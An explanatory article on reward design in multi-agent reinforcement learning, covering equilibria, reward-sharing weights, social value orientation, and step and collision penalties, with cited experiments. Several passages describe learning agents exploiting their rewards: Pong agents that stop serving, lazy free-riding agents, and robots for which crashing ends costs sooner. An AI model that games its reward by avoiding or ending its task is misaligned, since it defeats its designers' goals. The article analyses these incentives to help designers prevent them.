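# Reward design in multi-agent reinforcement learning: task rewards, step costs, and penalties for collisions and unhelpful actions

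## Agents, rewards and equilibria

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Multi-agent reinforcement learning deals with several such programs in one environment, like robots in a warehouse or cars at a junction. A designer decides what earns or loses reward, and how much. These amounts are the learners' only guide, so they shape how the learners behave towards one another. A robot that loses a lot of reward for each second of delay and very little for a collision may well learn to push past others, while one with the two penalties reversed may not move at all.

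### What one agent maximises

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a robot, a simulated car or a player in a video game. At each time step it observes its surroundings and picks an action, then the environment changes and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its observations to actions, usually by giving a probability for each available action. An episode is one run from a starting state to a time limit or a terminal event, such as reaching a goal. No rewards or costs count after the episode ends.

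The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over the episode. Most work discounts this sum, so that a reward t steps ahead counts for only γᵗ of its face value, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives two equivalent interpretations of the discount factor γ. It can be how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, or the probability that the process continues after each step. In the book's example, a Mars rover's battery has a 0.05 probability of failing after each move, so γ is 0.95. Under either interpretation, with γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 twenty steps away is worth about 0.36 now. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends. If no single reward exceeds r, the return cannot exceed r/(1 − γ).

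The textbook treats the discount factor γ as part of the problem, not as a setting of the algorithm. This matters for reward design because discounting already makes later rewards worth less. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), Littman trained agents on a miniature game of soccer with no penalty for each step, but with γ at 0.9 an early goal was still worth more than a late one. He also pointed out that some games have no optimal strategy without discounting, because the players do best to postpone a risky move forever.

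### Several agents at once

The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, also known as the stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Littman's paper put it to use in reinforcement learning. A Markov game consists of a set of agents numbered 1 to n, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state once all the agents have acted. To this the designer adds one reward function per agent, rᵢ, which may depend on the state, on everybody's actions and on the state that follows. Agent i then tries to maximise its expected discounted return:

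Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

Here sₜ is the state at time t, aₜ is the joint action (the list of what every agent does at that step), and E is the average over randomness in the environment and the policies. Agent i's return depends on all the policies listed in brackets on the left, π₁ to πₙ, but the agent controls only its own. So in general no policy is best regardless of what the other agents do. Driving fast through a junction may work well if the other driver is timid but cause a crash if the other driver is also fast.

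Game theory's usual way round this is the equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of everyone except agent i, the condition is

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Jᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ, whatever state the game starts from. *Algorithms in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a review, credits Fink with the proof, in 1964, that every discounted stochastic game has at least one equilibrium in policies that do not change over time. Those policies may have to be random. In rock, paper, scissors, any player who always makes the same choice loses to an opponent who knows it.

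An equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. In the textbook's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate lose 1 each and two who defect lose 3 each, while a lone defector loses nothing and the other player loses 5. Each player loses less by defecting, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would lose less by cooperating. Other games have several equilibria, and the agents must reach the same one. Learning agents may also fail to reach any equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), a survey of the theory, describes cases in which learning cycles without converging, and a long-running dispute over whether convergence to equilibrium is the right goal. It is safest to think of equilibria as points where learning could settle.

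Researchers sort Markov games by how the agents' reward functions relate to each other. In a fully cooperative game, all agents have the same reward function. In a zero-sum game, the agents' rewards add to zero at every step, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. All other games are called mixed-motive, or general-sum, and in these the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

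Reward design, as much as the environment, determines whether a game is fully cooperative, zero-sum or mixed-motive. Albrecht and colleagues describe a foraging task in which agents move around a grid and collect items, some of which take two agents to lift. The game is fully cooperative if every agent gets 1 point whenever anyone collects an item, but mixed-motive if only the agents that lifted the item get the point. Penalties can also change the type of game. A race in which the winner gains what the loser loses is zero-sum, but it stops being zero-sum if the designer penalizes both racers for a crash, because they then share an interest in avoiding one.

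### Why the training set-up matters

Agents trained on the same reward can learn to behave differently. In Littman's soccer game, every player earned 1 point per goal. Two players learned by Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. One trained against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against another Q-learner. Against a hand-written opponent, the first won 26.1% of its games and the second won 76.3%, a difference that Littman attributed largely to luck. He then trained a new challenger to beat each player, and neither Q-learner won a game against its challenger. Two other players, trained with a rule that assumes the worst about the opponent, won 35.0% and 37.5% of their games against their own challengers. The game is tiny and the experiment is three decades old, but the players differed only in their training.

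The simplest arrangement is independent learning, in which each agent runs its own algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Because the other agents are also learning, a strategy that once worked with a partner may later fail, and the convergence proofs for single agents no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues note that the method still often does well enough in practice.

Centralised training with decentralised execution gives the learners extra information during training. A critic, which is a network that estimates returns, receives the full state and everyone's actions, while each policy receives only what its own agent will observe later. The designer discards the critic after training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the dominant approach to cooperative problems. Its advantage is clearest in these problems because a common reward lets the trainer treat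 the team almost as one agent. Zhang and colleagues found that it simplifies the theory much less when agents have different goals.

Designers can combine parameter sharing with either arrangement. All agents then run copies of one network, which learns from every agent's experience. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) compared nine algorithms with and without parameter sharing. Sharing parameters raised average returns in every environment except the matrix games, in which a small table gives the payoffs. The average increases did not appear statistically significant, but the gains were large for some harder tasks with rare rewards.

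Agents that share a policy network can fail at some tasks that require them to act differently, because two agents with the same view have the same action probabilities. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) tested this on a game in which two agents each pick one of two actions and earn a point only if their picks differ. Six shared-policy methods never succeeded when each agent took its top-rated action, and succeeded half the time when the agents drew their actions at random. Random draws can't do better than this, because if both agents choose the first action with probability p, they differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/2. The paper's solution, in which each agent draws a random number at every step and the ranking of the numbers breaks the tie, succeeded every time.

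No reward, however large, would have had that effect. If two identical robots block each other, raising the penalty may not address the cause.

A simpler remedy is to add an identity number to each agent's observation, as *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) recommends, but this does not always work. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021), agents with separate networks each easily learned to go to their own colour, while agents sharing a network had trouble even with identity numbers. On tasks with very rare rewards, the shared network did better and the separate networks made no progress.

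Agents that learn separately can also take on different roles without being assigned them. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, had two agents cross paths on a grid from symmetrical starting points. One learned to go straight and the other to give way, and their roles depended on which agent happened to find the goal first. The paper gives no count of training runs, so it is unclear how reliably this happens.

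### The reward as a weighted sum

Reddi and Vinnicombe's reward is typical of the genre. An agent gained a reward for reaching the far edge of the grid, lost a large amount for hitting the other agent or leaving by the wrong side, and lost a small amount for every frame until it arrived. Add penalties for unhelpful behaviour and the general form is

rᵢ = Rᵢ − c·1(under way) − K·1(collision) − h·1(failure to help) − f·1(failed attempt)

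where 1(…) equals 1 if the event in brackets occurs at that step and 0 if it does not. The terms are as follows.

- Rᵢ is the task reward, for what the designer actually wants done, such as reaching a goal or catching prey.
- c is the step cost, which the agent pays at every time step until a stated event such as arrival.
- K is the collision penalty, for running into another agent or an obstacle.
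- h is the failure-to-help penalty, for not acting when acting would have let another agent proceed. A robot that stays parked in a corridor while another needs to pass would pay it.
- f is the failed-attempt penalty, for trying a joint action that fails because the partner did not take part, as when one robot lifts its end of a table alone.

An "unhelpful action" is any action that h or f penalizes. Few designs use every term, and leaving one out is equivalent to setting it to zero.

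Doubling every term in an agent's reward doubles all its returns and leaves every comparison between policies unchanged, so the equilibria stay the same, although a particular algorithm may learn better or worse at a different scale. The equilibria depend on the ratios between terms, or exchange rates. Suppose the step cost c is 0.01 and the collision penalty K is 1. Without discounting, one collision lowers the return as much as a hundred steps of delay, so an agent that maximizes its expected return will accept a one-in-a-hundred risk of a collision to save two steps.

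### Rewards and outcomes

Agents train on the reward, but the designer usually wants to know about outcomes, such as how often the agents reach their goals (the success rate), how often they collide, how long they take, and how fairly they share the burden, for instance whether the same robot always waits. The return is a poor substitute for these outcome measures. With the step cost and collision penalty above, a loss of 1 could be a crash or a hundred slow steps. Returns are even less useful for comparing two reward designs, because raising K from 1 to 2 lowers the return of any policy that sometimes crashes, even if its behaviour is unchanged.

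Patil and colleagues had a similar problem in a foraging task. Their agents received a reward of 20 for each item of food and a penalty that grew with their distance from the food, summed over all the items. The agents scored lower when there was more food, which Patil and colleagues rightly call an artefact of the reward function. Littman had kept reward and evaluation separate by training his players on discounted goals but judging them by the share of games they won.

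### Two robots at a doorway

Several of these terms conflict when two robots reach a one-cell-wide doorway from opposite sides at the same moment. Each must choose Go or Wait without knowing what the other will choose. A robot that waits is delayed by d steps and incurs a step cost of c for each. The table gives robot A's payoff and then robot B's, where 0 is the payoff for getting through as if the other robot were not there.

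| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −K, −K | 0, −cd |
| **A waits** | −cd, 0 | −cd, −cd |

This is a mixed-motive game because both robots prefer to avoid a crash, but each would rather the other waited. The possible equilibria depend on how K compares with cd.

The table treats the encounter as a single choice, whereas real robots that had both waited would have to choose again. It also counts K as the only loss from a crash, but if a crash ends the episode, both robots lose the task reward as well. Finally, it leaves out discounting. With γ at 0.99, a five-step delay reduces the value of a future task reward by about 5%. If that reward is 1 and c is 0.01, the robot loses about as much through discounting as through step costs.

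## Individual, shared and opposed task rewards

The same task can be selfish, cooperative or competitive, depending on how it rewards each agent. If two robots chase one target, a catch can earn a point for the catcher alone or for both robots. It can also earn the catcher a point and take one from the other robot, in which case either robot can benefit from obstructing the other.

Designers often combine these arrangements. *Learning cooperative behaviours in adversarial multi-agent systems* (Wang, Das and Millard, 2023) simulates a sumo match in which two four-legged robots, Ant and Bug, face a slightly stronger one, Spider. Bug gained 500 when Spider left the arena, whichever teammate had pushed it, and lost 400 when either Bug or Ant fell off first. The task reward was therefore shared within the team and opposed to the rival. Over Bug's training, its team went from losing more often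 than it won to winning more often than it lost. Ant and Spider had finished learning beforehand, so the match was much easier to learn than one in which all three adapt at once.

### The sharing weight

Between a selfish reward and a fully shared one lies a continuous range, which designers usually describe with a single number:

r′ᵢ = (1 − w)·rᵢ + w·r̄₋ᵢ

Here rᵢ is agent i's own reward, r̄₋ᵢ is the mean reward of the other agents, and w is the sharing weight. The agent optimizes only its own reward when w = 0, weights its own reward and the others' mean equally when w = 1/2, and optimizes only the others' mean when w = 1.

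For two agents, a weight of w = 1/2 on the other agent's reward is the same as a team reward. In a larger group, that half is split among the other agents, so each counts for less than the agent itself. Weighting all n members equally requires w = (n − 1)/n, or about 0.86 for seven agents. If all agents use the same weight, sharing redistributes reward without changing the group's total.

The same idea has an angle form, called social value orientation, which comes from social psychology:

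r′ᵢ = cos φ·rᵢ + sin φ·r̄₋ᵢ

An agent with an angle φ of 0° is selfish, one with 45° weights its own reward and others' rewards equally, and one with 90° is purely altruistic. The two formulas express the same preferences when tan φ = w/(1 − w), so a sharing weight of 0.4 corresponds to about 34°.

The angle and w forms differ in two practical ways. First, the angle form can also represent competition. At −45°, an agent's reward is proportional to its own reward minus the others' average, which makes a two-agent game zero-sum. No finite w gives exactly this reward. Second, the angle form changes the scale of the reward, since cos φ + sin φ rises from 1 at 0° to about 1.41 at 45°. This doesn't change the agent's preferences if every reward term goes through the formula. But if the designer shares only the task reward and adds a collision penalty afterwards, the penalty weighs up to 29% less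 against the task reward than it would with the equivalent w.

### How much sharing a prisoner's dilemma needs

The prisoner's dilemma shows how sharing rewards removes a conflict of interest, and exactly how much sharing is enough. In one version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its partner gets 0. Selfish players both defect in this game.

Suppose both players share rewards with weight w. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 while its partner gets 5, so its reward after sharing is (1 − w)·0 + w·5 = 5w. The defector's reward after sharing is (1 − w)·5 + w·0 = 5(1 − w). When both players make the same choice, their payoffs are equal and sharing does not change them.

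| Own reward after sharing | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5w |
| **Defect** | 5(1 − w) | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5(1 − w), which means w > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5w > 1, which means w > 0.2. Cooperation is therefore dominant, or better whatever the partner does, when w > 0.4.

When w is between 0.2 and 0.4, each player's best reply is the opposite of what the other does. At w = 0.3, for example, a player does better to defect against a cooperator (earning 3.5 rather than 3) but to cooperate with a defector (1.5 rather than 1). A little sharing therefore turns the dilemma into a contest over who gives way, as in the doorway example, and in both non-random equilibria one player exploits the other.

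In a general prisoner's dilemma, let T be the lone defector's payoff, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection and S the lone cooperator's payoff. The same steps give two thresholds, (T − R)/(T − S) and (P − S)/(T − S), and w must exceed both. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) instead computes the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while still cooperating, which it calls the self-interest level. In the example, this level is 0.6. Rescaling the payoffs or adding a constant to all of them does not change it.

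Larger groups generally need more sharing. Much of the same team returned to the subject in a later paper, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, which includes a public goods game. In a simplified version, each of n players can put a dollar into a fund that multiplies it by k and divides the result equally. Contributing changes the player's own payoff by −1 + k/n and everyone else's by k/n. With sharing, the total effect on the contributor's reward is

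(1 − w)(−1 + k/n) + w·k/n = k/n − (1 − w)

so contributing pays when w > 1 − k/n. If the fund doubles the money, four players need a weight above 0.5 and ten players need one above 0.8. In the paper's own version, the fund multiplies small contributions by more than large ones, and a moderate amount of sharing then brings out only the small contributions.

Sharing rewards can help even when no agent can gain by exploiting another. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter, a hare is worth 3, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. A selfish hunter should hunt stag only if its partner will do so with a probability above 0.75. A hunter with a sharing weight of 1/2 should hunt stag at any probability above 0.375, because it also counts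 what its partner would lose by being left to hunt stag alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that making even one learner care about its partner's reward raised the chance of reaching the better equilibrium.

### From competition to cooperation in Pong

These thresholds mark where a different behaviour would bring more reward, but learning agents may switch at another point. *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2015) reports an early experiment on this with the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and a player scores when the other misses. Each paddle had its own Deep Q-Network, a neural network that estimates the return of each action from the screen image. The two networks learned independently for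 50 rounds of 250,000 time steps.

In the Pong experiments, the player who missed the ball always received −1. The player who scored received ρ, which the experimenters set to one of nine values from +1 to −1. When ρ is +1, the game is ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. When ρ is −1, both players receive −1 whenever the ball goes out, so their interests are identical.

Tampuu and colleagues had to change the game's rewards because mixing the two players' existing rewards would not have worked. In ordinary Pong, one player's +1 cancels the other's −1, so a sharing weight of 1/2 gives both players zero reward whatever they do.

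After training, each pair played ten games, and the experimenters measured three things. Paddle bounces per point show how long the players keep the ball in play. Wall bounces per paddle bounce show how often they hit angled shots, which are harder to return. Serving time is the number of frames before the player who has just scored relaunches the ball. If that player never chooses to serve, its occasional random actions relaunch the ball after slightly more than 400 frames on average.

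| Scorer's reward ρ | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Serving time (frames) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.75 | 7.6 | 0.83 | 129 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.5 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.7 | 0.01 | 393 |

Rallies were about equally long for the three highest values of ρ, then became shorter as ρ fell. They lengthened slightly once ρ was below zero, then jumped from about 6 bounces at −0.5 to more than 400 at −0.75. In some of these long rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge and hit the ball straight across. This position is safe because a random move can shift a paddle at the edge in only one direction. Angled shots almost disappeared, although the high count at +0.25 does not fit the trend.

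Serving changed at a different reward level. As the reward for scoring shrank, the players took longer to serve, and at zero and below they stopped serving at all. A player that cannot gain from a point has no reason to start one. This is the first example here of agents avoiding a penalty by not doing the task.

The late jump in rally length is harder to explain. When ρ is below zero, both players lose reward on every point, so both would do best if the ball never went out. Yet at ρ = −0.5 they still played short rallies. One way to see why is to split the reward into a common part, (ρ − 1)/2, which both players receive, and an opposed part, (ρ + 1)/2, which the scorer gains and the other player loses. The common loss is three times the opposed part at ρ = −0.5 and seven times at ρ = −0.75. During training the players made random moves 5% of the time, so most rallies were going to end anyway,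 and an agent that expects the ball to go out still loses less by scoring.

Tampuu and colleagues offer another reason. Q-learning tends to overestimate returns, and their competitive players both expected about +0.5 in most situations, although evenly matched opponents should expect about zero. They thought more accurate estimates might produce cooperation at higher values of ρ. The evidence for the jump is also thin. At ρ = −0.75 the standard deviation was 535 bounces, larger than the mean, because some rallies went on indefinitely. This spread is across ten test games, not repeated training runs, so another pair of networks might switch at a different value of ρ. The result is best taken as a demonstration that behaviour can change abruptly while the reward changes gradually.

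### Measuring the threshold in larger games

Willis and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds and varied the sharing weight, w. They used three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. They describe each setting by the share of reward that each agent keeps, 1 − w, but the figures here are converted to w.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents collect apples that regrow faster when more apples remain nearby and never regrow in a patch that has been picked bare. In Clean Up, seven agents also collect apples, but the apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. Selfish agents have a reason to pick too much in the first game and to clean too little in the second.

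To make the test difficult, the experimenters first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding the others gradually. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four kept the apples growing, but with five or more the agents stripped the patches and the harvest collapsed. The experimenters then introduced sharing, raising w in steps and training for another 9,000 episodes at each step. They looked for the lowest w at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they had measured.

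In Commons Harvest, the total averaged 295 at a weight of 0.67 and 540 at 0.71, and more sharing brought no further improvement. In Clean Up, it rose from 3,646 at 0.67 to 4,173 at 0.71 and 4,613 at 0.75, then fell to about 4,300 at higher weights. Because each agent divides the shared part among six others, its own apple still counts two and a half times as much as any one other agent's at a weight of 0.71, and twice as much at 0.75.

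Neither group needed the full team reward, which for seven agents is a weight of 0.86. In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues trained agents that had learned the game alone and so had not learned to act selfishly towards others. Both the threshold weight and the full team reward produced cooperation, but the threshold weight gave the best results in both games. Sharing slightly less than the threshold also worked, but more slowly. The threshold therefore depends on the agents' starting behaviour as well as the game, and agents that have already learned to act selfishly need more sharing before they cooperate.

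Recordings of Clean Up show that, before rewards were shared, three agents cleaned the river at the start, left as soon as apples appeared, and returned only when the apples had run out. After sharing, one of them cleaned full-time and picked no apples, and its reward came entirely from its share of the others' harvest. If that share exists only in the training signal, the cleaner gets no apples, and a designer who cares about fairness would have to count each agent's apples separately. Willis and colleagues estimated the threshold from the group's total alone.

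In Commons Harvest, even the cooperative groups of seven agents collected less than one agent did by itself. Willis and colleagues point out that all seven would have been better off if one had harvested alone while the others sat in a corner. Sharing rewards removed the incentive to overharvest, but the seven independent learners still did not learn to coordinate.

### When sharing makes learning worse

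In the third Melting Pot game, Externality Mushrooms, performance fell slightly as the agents shared more of their rewards. Five agents eat mushrooms that reward the eater, the whole group or only the others, depending on colour. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats the group-rewarding kind benefits later when others eat them too. Willis and colleagues had expected selfish agents to choose badly, but eating the group-rewarding kind was the better policy even for a selfish agent, so there was no real dilemma for sharing to resolve.

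Zhao and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *The impact of sociality regimes on heterogeneous cooperative-competitive multi-agent reinforcement learning*, found a far larger loss from sharing rewards in a predator-prey game. They compared selfish rewards with egalitarian ones, which count all teammates equally, and altruistic ones, which favour teammates over the agent itself. They normalised the weights so that sharing could not change the total reward. Selfish rewards worked best for both teams. The predators' rewards were about 100% higher than under egalitarian sharing and more than 400% higher than under altruistic sharing. For the prey, the differences were about 40% and 100%. The results were similar whether teammates were of one kind or mixed.

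Sharing rewards was meant to encourage teamwork but made the teams worse, most likely because it made the effect of each agent's own choices harder to detect. Suppose an agent's choice changes its own reward by δ and nobody else's, while everything else makes each agent's reward vary independently with standard deviation σ. With an individual reward, the agent has to detect an effect of δ against noise of σ. With the mean reward of n agents, it has to detect an effect of δ/n against noise of σ/√n. The effect is √n times smaller relative to the noise, so the agent needs about n times as many trials to learn the same thing. At a sharing weight of 1, it would never learn it, because its own success no longer affects its reward.

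This calculation leaves out any effect on teammates, which sharing is supposed to make agents notice. Sharing helps if those effects are large, as they are in Clean Up. If they are small, as when one predator can chase its prey without much harm to its teammates, sharing hurts because it adds noise and there is little conflict to remove. Zhao and Hernández-Orallo's percentages are differences in reward, so they do not translate directly into numbers of catches.

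A schedule that increases reward sharing over training can reduce the noise while agents learn the basics. OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, used a parameter called team spirit to mix each player's own reward with the average for its team of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) explains that low team spirit early in training gave players a clearer signal about their individual skills. The developers then raised it towards 1 because the final aim was for the team to win. Difference rewards, which reward an agent for what its own action added to the team's score, address the same problem without a schedule.

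#### Free-riding

An agent free-rides when it shares in what others achieve without contributing. Selfish rewards give agents an incentive to do this. In Clean Up, for example, everyone benefits from a clean river, but only the agent that cleans it loses time it could spend picking apples. A full team reward removes that incentive but can still produce "lazy agents", because an agent that stands still earns exactly as much as the partner doing the work. Standing still even scores better than trying if the agent's early, clumsy attempts get in its partner's way. Willis and colleagues suggest that this may be why their agents did better at the threshold, where each kept a larger stake in its own results, than with a full team reward. They did not test that explanation separately.

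The incentive to free-ride can also return if the designer shares the task reward but not the costs. Suppose any one of five agents can do a job worth 1 to the team, at a cost of 0.3 in extra steps. If they share the reward equally but each pays its own step costs, the agent that does the job gains 0.2 and loses 0.3. Each agent will therefore leave the job to the others, although the team would have gained 0.7. Sharing the step costs as well makes the job worth doing for any of them. The designer therefore has to choose which terms go through the sharing formula, as well as the value of w.

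### Sharing with particular agents

A uniform weight treats all the other agents alike, but most of them may have nothing to do with the agent's current problem. Some designs therefore decide whose reward counts. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, borrowed a rule from biology. They gave each agent a string of artificial genes and added every other agent's reward to its own, multiplied by h, the fraction of genes that the two have in common:

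r*ᵢ = rᵢ + Σ h(i, j)·rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

For two agents, h equals w/(1 − w). In a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own reward by c and raises the other's by b, cooperating is then the better choice when hb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, the condition in biology under which natural selection favours helping a relative. Two agents with three of their four genes in common would cooperate whenever b is more than a third larger than c.

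Rosseau and colleagues tested this with 64 Q-learners, one for each possible string of six two-valued genes. Each learner could recognise its opponents but could not see their genes. The agents learned to cooperate with opponents whose genes were similar enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule and to defect on the rest. Without the gene-based rewards, they all defected. In a second experiment, the agents could not recognise each other and had to use one strategy for everybody. More agents cooperated when they mostly met relatives.

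The first result follows almost directly from the payoffs, since the agents optimized only the immediate reward and the modified game gave them a dominant choice against each opponent. Rosseau and colleagues have not yet tested the rule in a game that unfolds over time. The rule lets a designer set up relationships that teams cannot express, such as agent A sharing rewards with both B and C while B and C remain opponents.

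In traffic, distance is a more obvious basis than similarity for choosing which agents' rewards to combine. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (Peng et al., 2021) presented CoPO, a method that mixes each simulated car's reward with the average reward of nearby cars. An angle sets the weight of each part, and CoPO adjusts this angle during training to improve the reward of the whole traffic system.

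He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas* against averaging rewards even over neighbours. The average includes agents not involved in the current conflict, and it hides which agent caused which outcome. Their system, SYLPH, steers agents across a grid to separate goals without collisions. Because all the agents run the same network, two that meet head-on have difficulty breaking the tie.

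More reward sharing cannot by itself break ties. If two robots at a doorway are both rewarded only for the team's total, they value "A first" and "B first" equally, and the reward gives them no basis for choosing. SYLPH addresses this by letting agents adopt different social value orientation angles, which set how much weight each agent gives to its own reward and to others' rewards.

It first plans each agent's shortest path, ignoring the others. It then looks for cells that two agents would cross in different directions, giving distant cells less weight, and assigns each agent a partner, the agent whose path conflicts most with its own. An agent keeps its partner until their conflict is gone, though that partner may have a third agent as its own partner. One part of the network picks one of five angles between 0° and 45°, and another picks the move. Each agent can see the angles of the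 agents it is linked to through partnerships.

The rewards are all zero or negative: −0.3 for each step away from the goal, −2 for a collision and −1 for every agent blocked. The angle determines how the agent's reward is mixed with its partner's, and a separate reward for choosing angles is proportional to the sum of the pair's rewards. In training, however, He and colleagues swap the two signals, updating the moves with estimates based on the pair's sum and the angles with estimates based on the mixed reward. Agents therefore learn their moves from the pair's joint interest as well as from the chosen angle, and it is difficult to say how much each contributes.

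When two agents' moves would collide, SYLPH breaks the tie by holding both in place and giving the collision penalty only to the agent with the larger angle. This gives the more considerate agent a stronger reason to find another route.

He and colleagues first tested SYLPH on two agents that had to swap ends of a corridor too narrow for them to pass each other. Four fifths of the maps had recesses where an agent could step aside, and the rest were I-shaped. On average, SYLPH's agents reached both goals, while a selfish baseline reached about 1.7 of the 2. The paper's explanation is that the baseline solved every map with recesses but got only one agent to its goal on the I-shaped ones. That would give an average of 1.8, so the baseline probably failed on some of the maps with recesses too.

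In an ablation study with eight agents on larger maps, He and colleagues tested SYLPH with parts removed to see what each one does. The baseline had neither SYLPH's transformer, a network component for interpreting the surroundings, nor its social features. The table shows how much sooner all the agents reached their goals with each added part.

| Reduction in episode length against the baseline | Random maps | Rooms | Mazes |
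|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 13.9% | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| Transformer and social orientation | 29.7% | 15.9% | 43.1% |
| Full SYLPH, with the tie rule | 38.9% | 33.0% | 58.9% |

The gains were largest in mazes, where long corridors force agents to give way. Blocking there fell from 27.2 incidents to 14.5 with the transformer, to 1.7 with social orientation and to 0.5 with the tie rule. But the social orientation step also added partner selection, communication and a new training method, so the separate effect of reward mixing is unclear. In rooms, the tie rule shortened episodes more than the social orientation step did.

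In a more direct test of the learned angles, He et al. replaced them with random ones, drawn once per episode or each time an agent changed partner. The agents could still complete some tasks, but SYLPH did significantly better on all three kinds of map. When the angles changed at random on every step, learning did not converge. So besides differing from their partners, agents have to choose an angle that suits the situation and keep it for a while.

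SYLPH outperformed the other learned planners in the comparison, but no learned planner matched LNS2, a conventional search program that plans all paths centrally and repairs conflicts between them.

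## Step costs

Designers add a step cost, a small negative reward at every time step until an event such as arrival, to make agents hurry. Discounting has the same effect, and many designs use both. Some also add an idle penalty, which discourages waiting by penalizing an agent more for standing still than for moving.

An agent that pays c per step for T steps loses cT in total without discounting. With discounting it loses

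c + γc + … + γᵀ⁻¹c = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

which never exceeds c/(1 − γ), however long the agent takes. At SYLPH's rate of 0.3 per step, with γ = 0.99, an endless wait costs 30.

### What a step cost adds to discounting

Suppose an agent receives a reward R when it arrives after T steps, and nothing else except the step cost. Its return is

γᵀR − c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) = γᵀ(R + c/(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ)

The last term is the same whatever the agent does, so the step cost has the same effect as a larger arrival reward. With R = 20, c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the agent behaves as if the arrival reward were 50. If arrival is the only source of reward and the only way to end the episode, this does not change which policy is best, because discounting already favours the fastest route. It matters when the agent can trade speed against something else. For example, a collision penalty of 2 is 10% of an arrival reward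 of 20 but only 4% of 50, so the agent will accept a higher risk of collision to save time.

Discounting and step costs differ more when the agent expects no reward. Discounting shrinks later penalties as well as later rewards, so an agent that expects only a penalty does best to delay it. A step cost accumulates from the first step whether or not the agent can earn a reward, and an agent that can't earn one can still reduce its total loss by ending the episode.

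If the task never ends and the cost applies at every step, no behaviour can avoid it. Writing V(s) for a policy's expected return from state s, the new value is

V′(s) = V(s) − c/(1 − γ)

for every policy and every state. Everything falls by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, and so do the equilibria of a Markov game. The same is true of episodes with a fixed length. (A particular algorithm may still learn faster or slower, since neural networks usually start with estimates near zero and a constant cost moves the true values away from there.) A step cost therefore influences behaviour only if some behaviour stops it. The designer has arrival in mind, but a crash that ends the episode stops it too.

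### When crashing is cheaper than carrying on

Suppose a collision costs K and ends the episode, and the agent expects to earn nothing for the next T steps. Crashing at once is the better choice when

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) > K

SYLPH's collision penalty is K = 2. With c = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the inequality holds from T = 7, so if collisions ended the episode, a robot that expected to be stuck for seven steps would do better to crash. He and colleagues avoid this problem by ending episodes only when all agents are on their goals or after 256 steps. If collisions ended episodes and there were no time limit, K would have to be at least 30 to remove the incentive to crash however long a robot expected to be stuck.

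A reward for arriving makes the agent more patient. If it expects to collect R after T steps, crashing is better only when

c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) − γᵀR > K

With R = 20 and the other values unchanged, that takes 58 steps instead of seven.

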